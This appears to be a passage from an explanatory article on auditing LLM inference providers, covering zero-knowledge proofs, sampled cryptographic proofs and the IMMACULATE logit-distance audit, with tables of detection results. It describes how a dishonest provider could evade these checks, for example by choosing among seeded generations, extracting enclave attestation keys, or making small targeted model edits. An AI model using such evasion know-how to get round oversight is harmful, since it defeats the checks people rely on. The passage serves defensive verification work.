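A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents it from switching to other weights later. For each request, the provider then proves that running the declared calculation on the committed weights and the prompt produces the output. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the model. An auditor who has the weights can confirm that the commitment matches them. The proof doesn't rely on a manufacturer's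 key, so physical access to the server doesn't help a dishonest provider.

Proof systems express a calculation as equations between whole numbers. Whole-number addition and multiplication translate easily, but floating-point arithmetic takes many extra equations because every operation also has to line up exponents and round. Most systems therefore prove the calculations of a fixed-point version of the model, in which whole numbers stand for fractions.

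Suppose the scale is 1,000. A weight of 0.1437 becomes 144 and an input of 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product is 360,000, and dividing by the scale gives 360, which stands for 0.360, compared with the exact product of 0.35925. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so the fixed-point model gives identical results on every machine.

However, the fixed-point model is another conversion of the audited weights. It has its own rounding errors, so it can choose a different token when two are nearly tied. If a host serves a BF16 model but proves the fixed-point version, the proof doesn't cover the computation that produced the answer. The host could serve the fixed-point model instead, but *IMMACULATE* notes that integer-only arithmetic is inefficient on modern GPUs.

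Proofs are also slow to produce. zkLLM, published in 2024, took about 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take more than four and a half days, although a single pass over the finished text could cover many tokens at once.

In March 2026, full proofs still took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method takes milliseconds. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers from a run, and the verifier asks to see a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input.

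The saving comes with weaker soundness, so a false claim is more likely to pass any one check. Anchuri and colleagues argue that repeated queries and penalties for providers who get caught make up for this. They tested the idea on an image model and on Llama-2-7B, and all three of their attempted methods for faking the intermediate numbers failed. Their security argument relies on the assumption that models that behave differently also have clearly different internal numbers, so it is less convincing for a small, targeted edit, such as the one that made a quantized Qwen model answer "hot".

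### Proving a distance

*IMMACULATE* avoids having to prove the served calculation exactly. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model and proves how far the logits were from those of a full-precision reference. An audit works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For each request, it records the logits behind every choice and returns a hash of this record with the answer. A shortened record takes about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.
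3. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, and asks for a proof only after receiving an answer.
4. The provider proves that the recorded logits lead to the delivered text and token count, and reveals how far they were from the reference.

As in Token-DiFR, the reference calculation follows the tokens that the server chose. For each token, the paper's main measure of distance is

TV = ½ · Σ_i |p_i − p*_i|

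where p_i is the probability that the served model gave token i and p*_i is the reference's. If the reference gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the server gave them 55%, 36% and 9%, the distance is half of 5 + 6 + 1 points, or 0.06. The distances for all the tokens form the logit distance distribution. The auditor sees this distribution but not the weights or the logits, and flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a threshold.

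The experiments treated servers running BF16 as honest. The dishonest servers used either FP8 or a smaller model from the same family. The first three columns of figures give the share of tokens with a distance above 0.1. The last two give the share of dishonest answers that the auditor flagged, across three sets of questions.

| Model | BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model | FP8 answers flagged | Smaller-model answers flagged |
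|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

Most FP8 answers pass because the researchers set the thresholds to make false alarms extremely rare. No honest answer in the tests raised an alarm. The researchers had far too few answers to measure the false-alarm rate directly, so they fitted a statistical model to the largest distances recorded for honest answers and estimated the rate at below one in 100,000.

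A low detection rate is enough if the provider cheats often. Suppose the provider uses FP8 for 10% of requests and the auditor flags 1% of those answers. Each audit then has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising an alarm. If the auditor runs 3,000 audits a day and rejects the provider after four alarms in one day, it has about a 35% chance of catching the provider each day and an almost 100% chance over a month. An honest provider has less than a one-in-10-million chance of failing on any given day.

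If a provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the same rule would have less than a 1% chance of catching it in a month. Counting alarms over the whole month works better, because the auditor would expect about nine from this provider and fewer than one from an honest provider.

*IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. It explicitly excludes attackers willing to spend extra computing power, so it offers little protection against someone who alters a single customer's answer. The provider also chooses the random seed, so it can still generate many answers and send the one it prefers.

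Recording the logits reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as running the model on a GPU. An answer that takes five seconds to generate would take 33 to 75 minutes to prove, and 3,000 such audits a day would keep roughly 70 to 160 machines busy. The researchers consider this load negligible for a service that handles billions of requests.

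Those times are for a prototype that recalculated the reference in FP32 inside an Intel enclave. The framework also allows zero-knowledge proofs, but the prototype did not use them. It works with any type of GPU but relies on the enclave's attestation to authenticate the result. The enclave used Intel TDX, one of the targets of TEE.fail, and a provider that had extracted its attestation key could report any distances it chose.
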